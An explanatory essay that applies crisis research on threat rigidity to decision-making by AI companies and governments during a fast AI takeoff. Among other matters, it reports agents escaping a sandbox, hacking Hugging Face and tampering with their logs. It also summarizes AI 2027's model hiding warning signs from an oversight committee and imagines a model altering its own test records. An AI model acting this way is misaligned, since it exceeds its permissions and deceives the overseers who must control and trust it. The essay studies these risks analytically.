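# Would AI developers and governments narrow their decision-making during a fast AI takeoff?

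## What crisis research says about threatened organizations, and what a fast AI takeoff would be

According to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, people, groups and organizations that feel threatened take in less information, concentrate control among fewer people and fall back on well-learned responses. The organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed it in 1981, and management scholars have used it widely since. A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical speedup in AI progress that would bring years of advances in months or less. Many writers call it an intelligence explosion.

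If AI progress sped up sharply, the heads of a few companies and governments would have to make large decisions in very little time. The older research on crises gives some reason to expect that they would consult fewer people and rely on what they already know. Staw and colleagues did not write about AI, so applying their hypothesis to AI companies is an inference. A reader can accept the crisis research and still doubt that inference.

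### What makes a situation a crisis

Crisis researchers define "crisis" more narrowly than most people do. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart say that a crisis combines serious threat, time pressure and uncertainty. The threat is to something a community values highly, such as safety or health, or to a system the community needs to survive. Time pressure means that the people in charge believe they must act soon. Climate change and future pension deficits are serious threats, but Boin and 't Hart point out that they cause little sense of crisis among policymakers, whose political careers will mostly be over before the harm arrives. Uncertainty means that officials may not know what is happening or what any given response would do.

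Whether a situation becomes a crisis depends partly on how people perceive it. The anthrax scare of 2001 killed few people but frightened much of the American public, while other serious dangers build up for years without anyone in authority treating them as a crisis. A sharp acceleration inside an AI company would therefore become a crisis, in this sense, only when people with the power to act saw it as one.

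An older definition of crisis, from the political scientist Charles Hermann, also required a threat and a short time to respond, but it required surprise rather than the uncertainty that later writers use. It appears in *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations* (1963), which Boin (2008) reprints in the collection *Crisis Management*. Hermann took surprise to mean that the organization had not recognized the event as a possibility. A fast takeoff would be an odd crisis by that test, because the companies that might start one are openly trying to automate AI research. Particular events within it could still surprise everyone.

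### How a threat leads to a familiar response

The 1981 model starts with a threat. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) summarizes this as an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. Two changes follow. The first is restriction of information, in which people use fewer sources and channels, consider fewer options and share less information. The second is constriction of control, in which decisions move to fewer people higher up. Both changes push the organization toward a familiar response, called the dominant response in the research literature, which it chooses because it already knows how to carry it out, whether or not it fits. "Narrowing" here means all three effects together.

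Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, spell out how the information step leads to the last one: decision-makers who seek and use less varied information are left with a smaller range of responses. Constriction of control has a rationale of its own. According to Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Staw and colleagues saw it as adaptive, because it puts responsibility with the people most central to the organization's values and goals. (Driskell and Salas's own experiment found high-ranking partners becoming more open to advice under stress, which is one of several results that complicate the theory.)

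Staw and colleagues proposed that the same sequence occurs at three levels. In an individual, anxiety drives it. *Resilience mechanisms at work*, a paper on psychological resilience, describes their thesis that anxiety narrows what a person perceives and takes in, limits what they are ready to do, and makes their behavior more habitual.

How a group responds to a threat depends on where members think it comes from and whether they expect to beat it, according to Psych Safety's summary of the 1981 paper *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. If the threat seems to come from outside and members believe they can beat it, they draw together, back the existing leader, press one another to agree and ignore divergent proposals. Influence also moves to the center. If members blame the group's own failings or do not expect to prevail, the prediction is the opposite: cohesion drops,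 the leader's position weakens, members voice dissent and control loosens.

Discussions of threat-rigidity often leave out that second branch, which could matter for AI. A company that feared a rival's progress would face an outside threat, but one that discovered a dangerous flaw in its own model might see an internal failing, and the theory would then predict open argument and unstable leadership. This is an extrapolation, since the 1981 theory was not developed with such a case in mind.

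In their analysis of groups, Staw and colleagues also reinterpreted groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's theory that close-knit groups suppress doubts and so decide badly. Every case Janis built the theory on involved an external threat, and Staw and colleagues suggested that the threat may have started the process. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

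At the level of the whole organization, they described a "mechanistic shift," in which management centralizes control, conserves resources, restricts the flow of information and relies on practiced routines. Amabile and Conti looked for the effects of such a shift at an electronics company of more than 30,000 people that was cutting its workforce by 12 to 15 percent. They compared survey data from before the announcement with three later surveys, each of a fresh sample of staff. Employees' ratings of the creativity of their work fell and were still below the starting level five months after the layoffs officially ended, although their ratings of productivity had recovered by then. These ratings reflect staff perceptions, and they are better evidence about the loss of new ideas than about who held control.

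#### When the familiar response helps

Psych Safety reports that Staw and colleagues, in the original paper, called the effect of rigidity two-edged, since it raises an organization's chances of survival in some conditions and of extinction in others. When a threat resembles past ones and change is gradual, repeating what worked before may be exactly right. When the change is radical, old lessons no longer apply and rigidity makes the threat worse. A retailer that cuts its stock in a recession because that got it through the last one is probably acting sensibly. If the same retailer cuts stock because its customers have moved to online shops, it is applying an old solution to a different problem. Later users of the theory have tended to keep only the harmful half, and Sutcliffe and Vogus note that this was never the original intention.

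For AI, then, much depends on whether a fast takeoff would resemble anything decision-makers had handled before. A new product race might be familiar to them, but a period in which AI systems did nearly all the research would have no close precedent.

Staw and colleagues built their model from existing studies and collected no new data. The evidence on individuals came largely from experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies they combined used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of "threat" and "control." They acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the subsequent literature and found that the theory was popular but that researchers had developed it little. Among the questions still open were which threats produce rigid responses, and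 in what circumstances. The model is therefore best treated as a well-argued proposition that organizations tend to narrow their decision-making under threat. It does not provide a rate at which they narrow or a threshold of threat at which they start.

### Hermann on communication and authority

Hermann's 1963 article had addressed part of this subject eighteen years earlier, with more attention to the internal workings of organizations. It presents fourteen linked propositions about how a crisis can damage an organization, two of which directly describe narrowing.

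One is that the number of communication channels falls. Hermann cited an interview study at the US State Department in which officials consulted fewer people as time pressure rose. Another example was the American spy plane that came down in the Soviet Union in 1960. A small group met the president and decided that the State Department would issue all statements, but the White House press secretary heard late and announced that NASA would release bulletins too. But Hermann added that the channels that stay open may carry more than anyone can absorb, so a leader can be swamped with messages and still be badly informed.

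Hermann's other proposition is that authority contracts. Decisions may move up the hierarchy, or fewer people may take part in them. Hermann also counted a case in which the same people stay in charge but have to use their authority far more often, which can happen without anyone seizing power, simply because there are more decisions to make. The State Department study again supplied evidence: the more a problem endangered American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response. But more dangerous problems also required more coordination, which fits poorly with the idea that fewer people take part.

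From there the propositions form a loop, in which concentrating authority puts more stress on the few who hold it, and that stress leads them to use still fewer communication channels. Hermann's example was the French General Staff in the first month of the First World War, which held to its planned offensive while neglecting field commanders who were trying to warn of a German envelopment. An unfamiliar situation forces leaders into some trial and error, but leaders who have lost their feedback do not find out about their errors.

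Hermann offered these cases as illustrations, not proof. Hermann also deliberately discussed only the damage a crisis can do, while acknowledging that it can unite an organization and lead to suitable innovations.

The corresponding idea in public administration is the centralization thesis, the expectation that government decision-making becomes highly centralized in a crisis. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) state this thesis in *Crisis Decision Making* and then qualify it.

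### What a fast takeoff would be

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of a fast takeoff in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their group includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) with a commercial interest in the subject.

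Accounts of a fast AI takeoff concentrate on software, meaning better algorithms, data and research methods running on existing computers. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a better AI model can start working on AI research almost at once. This makes a fast feedback loop possible, in which AI systems do research that yields more capable or cheaper systems, which then form a larger and better research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one developer's computers could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

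Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so a bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress. Economists describe the balance between added effort and growing difficulty with the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added effort and progress gradually slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

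In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the quality of AI software, *A*, grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is research effort, λ expresses how much extra effort adds to output, and β expresses how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Once AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It therefore increases whenever λ exceeds β, which is the same as *r* exceeding 1.

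The numbers come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and obtained central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, and add up nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. Their headline projection is therefore a tenfold speed-up within roughly a year and a half of full automation, provided that *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck emerges.

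The conclusion depends heavily on those provisos. The 90 percent intervals around the three estimates of *r* run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and some apparent software progress may be due to more hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make *r* higher. On the same figures, ever-shorter doublings add up to infinite progress after about 19 months, and Chan and colleagues say that models of this kind break down at that extreme.

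### What could slow it, and what developers report

Diminishing returns are one of several things that could slow a takeoff. Another is the need for computing power to run experiments. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software progress alone could not produce a takeoff. It might do so if small experiments remain informative about large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data.

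Training data could also run short, although in mathematics and coding AI systems now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI research has some of this advantage, and biology has less because its experiments are slow and noisy.

AI may also prove unable to do some tasks. In one theoretical model, which covers hardware as well as software, fast enough automation of other tasks could in principle make up for these bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks they would be or how much they would slow progress. Some work also takes a long time, such as training a frontier model, which can last three months or more. Developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, but it is unclear how far that would get them.

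Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. In broader terms, OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says that AI has some role in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas.

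All of these measure how much of the work AI does, which can differ widely from how much it speeds up research. As a rough illustration, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about a third faster. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off a takeoff, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days, and that high benchmark scores do not always lead to real productivity.

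However, the length of task that AI can finish has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI would be completing research projects of several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative, but they take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

Outsiders would have trouble telling how close a takeoff was. Developers use their newest models inside the company first, which is called internal deployment, and most of the relevant data stays there. What they publish about automation is voluntary and uneven. A few hundred people at one company could therefore see the start of a takeoff well before any government knew of it.

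In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century compressed into ten years to explore how acceleration would affect decisions. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

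MacAskill and Moorhouse add that human thought and conversation would not speed up along with the technology, and neither would many official procedures, so a takeoff would differ from history simply running faster. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must give 15 days' public notice before an advisory committee meets, and which held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. At ten times the present pace of progress, as much technical change would happen during a 15-day notice period as now happens in five months.

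## The argument that leaders would narrow counsel, restrict information and repeat familiar responses

Nobody appears to have applied threat-rigidity to AI by name. Anyone who predicts that a fast takeoff would narrow decision-making therefore has to join two bodies of work that grew up separately, the research on organizations in crisis and the newer writing on automated AI research. The argument has four steps:

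1. The heads of AI companies and governments would see a takeoff as a threat.
2. Leaders who feel threatened narrow their decision-making.
3. A takeoff would be new, so familiar responses would often fit it badly.
4. Nobody could undo some of the decisions made during it.

If all four steps are right, a small and poorly informed group would respond to an unfamiliar problem with methods meant for older ones, and would sometimes have no chance to correct the result. Some steps have better support than others, and the argument depends on all of them. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 41 percent chance.

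Some papers make parts of this argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies research on government crisis planning to AI. They cover speed and planning, but not how a threat affects the people in charge. That part of the argument is an inference from the model of Staw and colleagues.

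### Why leaders would feel threatened

Those who were behind would have the plainest reason to feel threatened. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the imminent arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it." A country that was ahead might also expect an attack. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use a takeoff to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push rivals to threaten or take preemptive action.

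Theft is another worry, since a rival that copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) benefits from years of work. The forecasters Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents.

Developers have also lost control of their own systems on a small scale. Chan and colleagues describe an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If a more capable system did this during a takeoff, its behavior would alarm almost any executive, as would the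 public's reaction if the news got out.

So leaders would probably feel threatened, but the threat may not be the kind that narrows decision-making. The 1981 model predicts that a group will unite against a rival but argue openly over its own failures. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders see the takeoff mainly as a race.

Leaders might also see a takeoff as an opportunity. The companies that could start one are trying to do so, and an executive whose models are pulling ahead may be elated. They could still decide rashly and with little advice, but threat-rigidity would not explain it.

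### From threat to fewer advisers, with or without fear

Crisis research supports the second step only as a general tendency. A takeoff adds a reason to consult fewer people that does not depend on anxiety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates uneven acceleration with an imagined century with the same technical change but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders in that position would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. If decisions came ten times as often and the working day stayed the same length, each would get a tenth of the attention. Even a calm leader might then cut consultation, because it is one of the easiest things to cut.

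Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that democracies might choose to respond to the speed of events by deliberating less and giving authority to one trusted leader who can act fast. Davidson calls this extremely dangerous and would rather use AI to speed up consultation. Centralizing power on purpose is not threat-rigidity as Staw and colleagues described it, but it would look much the same to an outside observer.

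#### How much progress fits into a review

Ordinary review periods show how severe the time pressure could be. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a 30-day review would span about ten months of progress at today's rate, and a 14-day wait would span about four and a half months. Reviewers would have to finish in three days for no more progress to occur during the review than occurs in 30 days now.

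These figures assume a constant pace, but the pace would rise during a takeoff. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If a 30-day review started when the next doubling would take a tenth as long as one does today, the pace would be about twenty times today's by the end of the review. The review would have spanned roughly a year of progress at today's pace, instead of the ten months that a constant pace would imply. The longer the review, the more the constant-pace figure understates the progress made during it.

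The arithmetic assumes that research continues during the review. If the developer stops work, reviewers won't fall behind its research, and how much ground it loses by waiting depends on its rivals. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, though its authors suspect the gap is larger. A rival advancing at ten times today's pace would cover four months of present-day progress in about 12 days, so a 14-day wait could use up the whole lead.

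That last calculation holds only if the rival is also in a takeoff, and a competitor with fewer chips or weaker models might not be. If the rival is slower, the leader has more time than it seems to have. But leaders who did not know how fast a rival was moving might assume the worst. They would be most tempted to leave out of decisions those who take longest to answer, such as outside evaluators, allied governments and legislatures.

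### Old responses to a new situation

Familiar responses might work well for the parts of a takeoff that would resemble older situations. Companies know how to respond to a break-in, and governments have long experience of keeping military technology from rivals. These responses would be inadequate where they address only the familiar part of a problem. Tighter security does not stop a model from deceiving the people who train it, and a quick software patch may remove the symptom that staff noticed without fixing its cause.

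*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that the usual methods of government planning exclude, by definition, the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI will introduce. The British government's risk register, for instance, classes AI as a chronic risk, a lasting problem rather than a sudden emergency. Predictions and scenarios about advanced AI exist, but according to the paper, nobody has turned them into statements of what a government must be able to do.

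New reporting laws have a similar weakness. The European Union's AI Act has required reports of serious incidents since August 2026, California's SB 53 has imposed reporting duties since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that all three rely on a recipient who can find the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If no agency can do that, a company could follow the familiar procedure, file its report on time and still get no useful help.

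This is decent evidence that governments have not prepared for a takeoff, but it does not show that they would repeat an old response during one, since people with no plan sometimes improvise.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

In most crises, leaders who choose badly can change course later, though some harm may be done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a takeoff would bring many consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with some opportunities closing early and early choices setting precedents. Institutions usually learn by trial and error over decades, which would be too slow.

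Some mistaken decisions about AI would be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system (one with aims its developer did not intend) could corrupt the development of its successors. A company that approved such a system for internal research could therefore affect every later model, perhaps without knowing it. Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. An attack on a rival's data centers might start a war.

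Many decisions in a takeoff would be easy to reverse. A developer could cut its staff's access to a model on Monday and restore it on Friday. The argument depends on leaders making at least a few permanent decisions while consulting too few people, and nobody can say in advance how many of those there would be.

### What could make narrowing worse than in other crises

Even before a crisis begins, security rules limit who can know about an advanced model. An executive who wants a second opinion can ask only people with access, and the person who understands the problem best may not be among them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Some writers think such secrecy is justified, but it means that leaders in a takeoff would start with few advisers, and any new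 scare about theft would give them a defensible reason to consult even fewer.

Outsiders might also not know there was anything to ask about. In most disasters, reporters, local officials and victims bring leaders unwelcome facts they have not asked for. In a takeoff, the early evidence would be inside one company. Davidson points out that the company might never release its best model if it decided the model was worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover a developer's internal use of AI for research or do not specify what the developer must report.

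A president or chief executive normally depends on thousands of people to carry out a decision, and those people can object, delay or refuse. Davidson gives the example of officials who receive a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance and delay carrying it out. They limit what a leader can do, and they also tell the leader that something is wrong. If AI systems did these people's jobs and simply obeyed, the leader would no longer face that resistance or get that warning.

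In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this concern to exclusive access, where a small group can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Such a group could plan, persuade and hack better than any court, legislature or rival company, and would need few human helpers. Chan and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that automating key functions of the state could reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power. They write that checks on power work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else.

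The exclusive-access argument is about people who set out to take power, or who find that they can. Threat-rigidity gives no reason to expect that ambition, but it could lead to exclusive access unintentionally. If a company let fewer and fewer people use its best model only because it feared theft, it would still create the conditions for someone inside to abuse that access later.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Similar capabilities might spread to other companies and countries soon enough to preserve the balance between them, and AI could speed up safety research too. Davidson thinks that AI advisers could gather information for policymakers and even negotiate between governments at machine speed, leaving the final decision to people. If that worked, leaders could consult more widely in a takeoff than they do now.

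Whether AI advice would widen a leader's counsel depends on where it came from. A leader who put a question to a thousand copies of one model might be consulting only one source, since the copies would share the same training and blind spots. If they replaced twenty human advisers who disagreed with one another, the leader would hear fewer independent views despite receiving more advice.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

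*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a work of fiction that gives the most detailed picture of decision-making in a takeoff. It describes month by month how an American company called OpenBrain automates its research and begins a takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as a forecast, based on trends, interviews and what they thought would happen next, and they say that much of it is guesswork.

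In the AI 2027 scenario, 250 people and some Chinese spies know the full abilities of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in January 2027. Fifty of the 250 are government officials and the rest work for the company, only ten of them on the team that tries to make the model's aims match its instructions. The company does not tell the British government about later models, because its agreement to share them before "deployment" covers only release to the outside world. In May, a military contract starts to require security clearances. The company then sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathize with AI safety and might talk to the press. AI is doing so much of the work by then that losing them does the company little harm.

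By September the model is Agent-4, and researchers find signs that it is working against them. They want to stop using it. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese project is only two months behind. Someone leaks the researchers' memo, Congress sends subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The researchers and their opponents both present their cases to the committee.

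Here the story splits into two endings, each following a 6–4 committee vote. In one, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away and management ignores the memos that follow. Agent-4 builds a successor that learns what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say increases its expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them contradicting one another and shuts the system down.

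All three parts of narrowing appear in this account. Few people have the information, a committee of ten makes the decision, and in the first ending the company patches the problem much as it patched earlier ones. The account also includes a leak, a hearing for the dissenters and a successful decision to widen the group, so it evidently doesn't present narrowing as inevitable. Only two votes on the same small committee separate the good decision in one ending from the disastrous decision in the other.

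None of this is evidence that real leaders would behave this way, because Kokotajlo and colleagues decided how the committee would vote and what the outside researchers would find. The scenario does offer a believable mechanism that the 1981 model lacks, in which an AI system filters the committee's information and the members don't know that it has narrowed. In the scenario, shutting down the dangerous model does not settle who controls the next one. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the scenario's outcome as either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

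#### What its authors have revised

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, has since changed several of the scenario's assumptions. In the original, one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of the others. The nonprofit's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong domestic competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With more competitors, no single committee would decide everything, but each company would have less time to ask for advice.

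The dates have moved in both directions. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that real progress had run at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario. They also began to account for the time it takes to train a model before developers can benefit from a new method, which lowered their estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

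They judged their mid-2026 forecast for China more of a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to merge its AI companies into one national project that year, but as far as they could tell, this had not happened. That weakens one source of pressure in the story, since fear of a centralized Chinese project close behind persuades OpenBrain's leaders to carry on.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommendation to accompany its forecasts, which describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. These proposals would give more people information and a say in decisions. A critical reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how to make computing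 power visible to governments but contains no decision procedures. Transparency would let more people see a takeoff coming, but it would not determine who gets a vote.

### How to tell whether narrowing has happened

This prediction could easily seem confirmed even if it were wrong, because any important decision involves some secrecy and a limited number of people. The table lists signs that would count for and against each effect. These signs follow from the definitions in the crisis research, but choosing them for AI is a matter of judgment.

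| Effect | What one would see in a company | What one would see in a government | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction of information | Fewer teams see test results; decision papers contain fewer options; outside evaluators get less time or access | Officials consult fewer agencies and outside experts; allies and legislators hear later | Leaders consult more independent sources than before, and bad news reaches them |
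| Constriction of control | Top executives take over choices that research or safety teams used to make, or overrule them more often | Decisions move from agencies to the head of government's staff | Teams or agencies gain authority, or an outside body gains a veto and uses it |
| Familiar responses | Managers patch the fault and continue, or start the next training run, without weighing other choices | Officials apply export controls, secrecy rules or an existing emergency plan without asking whether it fits | Leaders try something new, or compare a known response with alternatives and find that it fits |

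Each effect should be assessed separately, because one can occur without another. A president might take personal control of AI policy while consulting more experts than any agency had, which would concentrate control without restricting information. A company could do the reverse by leaving decisions with its research teams but telling each of them less.

A secret decision made by a few people shows narrowing only by comparison with earlier decisions that were less secret or involved more people. AI companies kept research secret and gave their chief executives a great deal of power before anyone feared a takeoff, and governments have always handled intelligence in small groups. Suppose ten executives approve a new model during a scare, after 15 researchers have seen the safety results. If ten executives also approved the last three models, and 40 researchers used to see the results before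 approval, then information has become more restricted but control is no more concentrated than before.

The comparison also has to be between decisions of similar importance. In Hermann's State Department example, more dangerous problems went to more senior officials for approval, as they would in any sensible bureaucracy. Even if everyone were calm, a decision about a model that can run a research laboratory would go higher up than one about a slightly better chatbot. A change that comes soon after leaders say they see a threat is better evidence than a gradual change over several years, which might come from the company's growth or a new law.

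Government orders, release dates and safety reports are often public, but lists of who attended a meeting or which options staff left out of a memo seldom are. If outsiders see no narrowing inside a company, that is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Advance plans make it harder to judge whether a familiar response is a mistake. A company that followed a rehearsed plan after a model escaped its control would be using a well-practiced routine under threat, as Staw and colleagues predicted. Whether that was a mistake would depend on whether the situation matched the one in the plan and whether anyone had checked.

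## The argument that crises also produce delegation, delay and new thinking

In many crises, junior staff took charge, a minister deliberately stayed out of it, or agencies fought one another over what to do, instead of a few people at the top making the decisions. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin collected such cases in 1993 because they thought the claim that crises centralize decision-making was too general. If they are right, threats narrow decision-making only under certain conditions, and anyone who predicts narrowing in a takeoff has to say whether those conditions would be present.

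### Why researchers expected centralization

't Hart and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to expect crises to centralize decision-making. Bureaucracies rely on predictable work and on having time for several layers of approval, and a crisis leaves them with neither. But researchers had used the word "centralization" for three separate results: a few executives and their closest advisers make the decisions, national government takes over from local government, or the public wants a strong leader and parliament stands aside. Each can happen without the others. For example, the US federal government could take AI policy away from the states and still consult hundreds of people.

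The choice of cases also made centralization look more common than it was. Early crisis research concentrated on international confrontations, in which a US president or a European monarch did decide with a small circle. Much of the contrary evidence came from riots, hostage-takings and industrial accidents, which often have no obvious central decision-maker.

Researchers had also focused on leaders and paid little attention to anyone else. After the 1987 ferry disaster off Zeebrugge, Belgium, the captains of nearby ships improvised a rescue that set the pattern for the whole operation. The senior politicians who assembled later could do little more than follow the reports, deal with the press and control a crowd of volunteers. 't Hart and colleagues conclude that people low in a hierarchy sometimes make the most important decisions.

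### When decisions move down

The Apollo 13 mission is their main example of what they call informal decentralization. After an explosion on the spacecraft, the flight managers still hoped for a moon landing, but the astronauts had felt the jolt and had a better idea of the damage. Ground control gradually gave up some authority, and the two groups worked out the return to Earth together.

Overload at the top can have the same effect. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, President Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Nixon quickly took up Kissinger's hint that the United States should put its nuclear forces on alert.

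Something similar could easily happen in an AI company. Suppose a monitoring system shows that a model used for research has altered the records of its own tests. Ten engineers understand the logs, and it would take them a day to explain the problem to the executives. The engineers restrict the model's access but let it keep working. By the time the chief executive hears of it, the model has contributed to its successor.

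In this imagined case, control has moved down, the opposite of what threat-rigidity predicts. But the engineers consulted nobody outside their own group, and Kissinger's promotion didn't bring many more people into the decision-making either. Delegation of this kind is evidence against constriction of control, but it does little to relieve the worry that too few people would decide.

Organizations can also delegate on purpose. According to 't Hart and colleagues, US presidents since Eisenhower have authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike disabled Washington. Such delegation lets a system keep working when its center fails. For the same reason, an AI company could let the security officer on duty shut down a model without calling the chief executive.

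Sometimes staff on the spot ignore the rules because they feel they have no time, a pattern that 't Hart and colleagues call situational dominance. A probable example, in their view, is the East German border guards' opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Another is the shooting down of an American spy plane at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, which they attribute to improvisation by local commanders. Either act could have changed the course of the Cold War, and neither was decided by a small, closed group of leaders.

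### When agencies compete, stall or do nothing

Agencies have to show in a crisis that they deserve their budgets, so rivalry between them often gets worse. The official crisis center may then be little more than a place where they bargain. In a takeoff, a commerce ministry might want to protect a leading company while the intelligence services want to lock down its models and the diplomats want to tell allies what is happening. Many people would have a say, though each agency might keep its best information to itself. 't Hart and colleagues call this kind of rivalry bureau-politics and see no reason to assume that it makes decisions worse.

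They also describe several ways of not deciding, all of which occurred during the 1985 disaster at the Heysel stadium in Brussels, when 39 people died before a football final. Officials never considered stopping the television broadcast of the match. The interior minister stayed at home and explicitly left the people at the stadium to decide whether the match should go ahead. Judicial authorities considered making arrests but judged that the police had too few officers to do it safely. The last two may not count as failures to act.

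A cabinet could similarly never meet about a takeoff because the science minister regards it as a security matter and the security minister regards it as a research matter. 't Hart and colleagues call it strategic evasion when an agency insists that a crisis is someone else's job. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives a useful test case, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials should be able to say who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what legal power could stop it. If they can't, each department may wait for another while the developer's next training run starts on schedule. The company would then in effect have made the government's decision, even though no leader had narrowed the decision-making.

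Inaction can also be deliberate. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, at first argued that Soviet missiles in Cuba made little difference because a missile could hit the United States from Moscow anyway. If he had persuaded the others, the government might have decided after some thought to do nothing.

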